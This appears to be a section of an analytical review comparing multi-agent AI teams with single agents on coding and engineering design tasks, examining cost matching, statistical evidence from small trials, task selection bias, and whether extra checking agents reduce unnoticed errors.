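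The gain was much larger on some hard tasks. In one, the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original program to see how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. When the researchers told the single agent to explore the original program before writing code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, it passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 points. Most of the team's apparent benefit on this task came from more thorough checking, which one agent could do when told to and which the newer model did without being told.

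Helpers were still an advantage in some very long runs. Lyu and colleagues ran both a team and a single agent on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the team overtook the single agent late in the run, except where the team's code broke. The single agent made faster early progress when the researchers periodically restarted it with an empty conversation, which suggests that long conversations hold it back.

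*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to teams. On 200 program-building tasks, GPT-5.6 teams beat single agents at three to seven times the cost. The researchers did not match the budgets, so we don't know how well a single agent would have done with the same money. Their most useful finding is that a lead agent that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated planning, coding and checking, at half the cost. Planning on these tasks largely means running the original program to learn what it does, so this finding agrees with the effect of Lyu and colleagues' instruction. Using more than four checking agents added little, because the extra agents found little new information about the program.

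### Eight successes against one

In the TopOptAgents comparison, only the success rule was clearly the same for both sides. Park and Chung's team of agents had up to 12 rounds of refinement, a skeleton program and notes on stress problems, while GPT-5.4 Thinking had one pass. The team ran on different and mostly older models, which probably put it at a disadvantage. EngiAgent's comparison has a similar weakness, because the systems it was compared with were built for other work.

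Fisher's exact test gives the probability that, if both systems were equally good, chance would divide the successes at least as unevenly as observed. For the L-shaped beam, with eight successes in ten trials against one, that probability is about 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. For the MBB beam, with ten successes against eight, there were only two failures in 20 trials. The chance that both would belong to the same system is 2 × (10/20) × (9/19), or about 0.47, so this result is no evidence that the team is better. With 30 trials each, the same success rates would give 30 successes against 24 and a probability of about 0.02.

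The test shows that the two systems differ, but not why. If a fresh attempt at the L-shaped beam succeeds 10% of the time and a check always recognises success, 13 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9¹³ = 75% of the time. That is close to the team's 80%, without any criticism or division of labour. The number of attempts could therefore account for much of the gap, although the 10% is a rough estimate from ten trials and no such perfect check exists. A fair test would let GPT-5.4 Thinking run and revise its own program 12 times with the same skeleton and notes, and would also run the team on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

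### What a few chosen tasks can establish

MCP-SIM's team and GPT-4's single attempt differed on six of their 12 tasks, all in the team's favour. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six favouring the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Twelve tasks are therefore enough to detect a very large gain, but too few to attribute a gain to a single component. Adding the shared record and the controller gained two tasks, for which the same calculation gives 0.5.

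After a perfect score on 12 tasks, a failure rate of one in five is still hard to rule out, even if the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask for. A team that solves 78% of such tasks in the long run would solve all 12 about 5% of the time.

Tasks chosen by a system's designers are not a random sample. Designers may, without meaning to mislead, pick tasks that suit their system or adjust its instructions while working on those same tasks. Park and Chung chose three problems ranging from familiar to unusual, which is a sensible way to find out where a team helps, but it makes the average gain depend on the mix. The team's lead averages 30 points over the cantilever, the MBB beam and the L-shaped beam, but would average 7 if a second cantilever replaced the L-shaped beam. Statistical tests don't correct for this, because they treat the choice of tasks as given. Once the developers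 have finalized the instructions, it is better to have someone outside the project choose the tasks, or to draw them at random from real requests.

### When one missed error is expensive

Defenders of teams can reply that equal cost is the wrong standard for engineering, because a few dollars of computing matter little if a wrong design reaches a building site. Suppose one agent costs $5 per design and lets 4 wrong designs in 100 through unnoticed, while a team costs $15 and lets 3 through. The team spends an extra $1,000 for each error it prevents, which is worthwhile if the error would mean replacing a beam in a finished building.

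This is a good argument, but most of the studies above don't test it, because they count correct answers rather than wrong answers that went unnoticed. A team that is right no more often than one agent could still be safer if it recognises its failures and refuses to approve them. Kim, Gu and colleagues offer some support for this. In their study, teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent.

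However, the argument supports adding agents only if they check the work effectively. The extra $10 could instead pay for a second solver or part of an engineer's time, so the team has to beat those alternatives too. Unguided debate is an especially poor choice. After debating the arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98 out of 100, but only 14.4% of their answers were right.

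It is also hard to show that a team has reduced a small risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unnoticed errors from 4% to 3%, an engineer would need more than 5,000 designs for the team and more than 5,000 for the single agent. Planting faults in the designs makes the test more practical, because every faulty design gives both the team and the single agent an error to catch.
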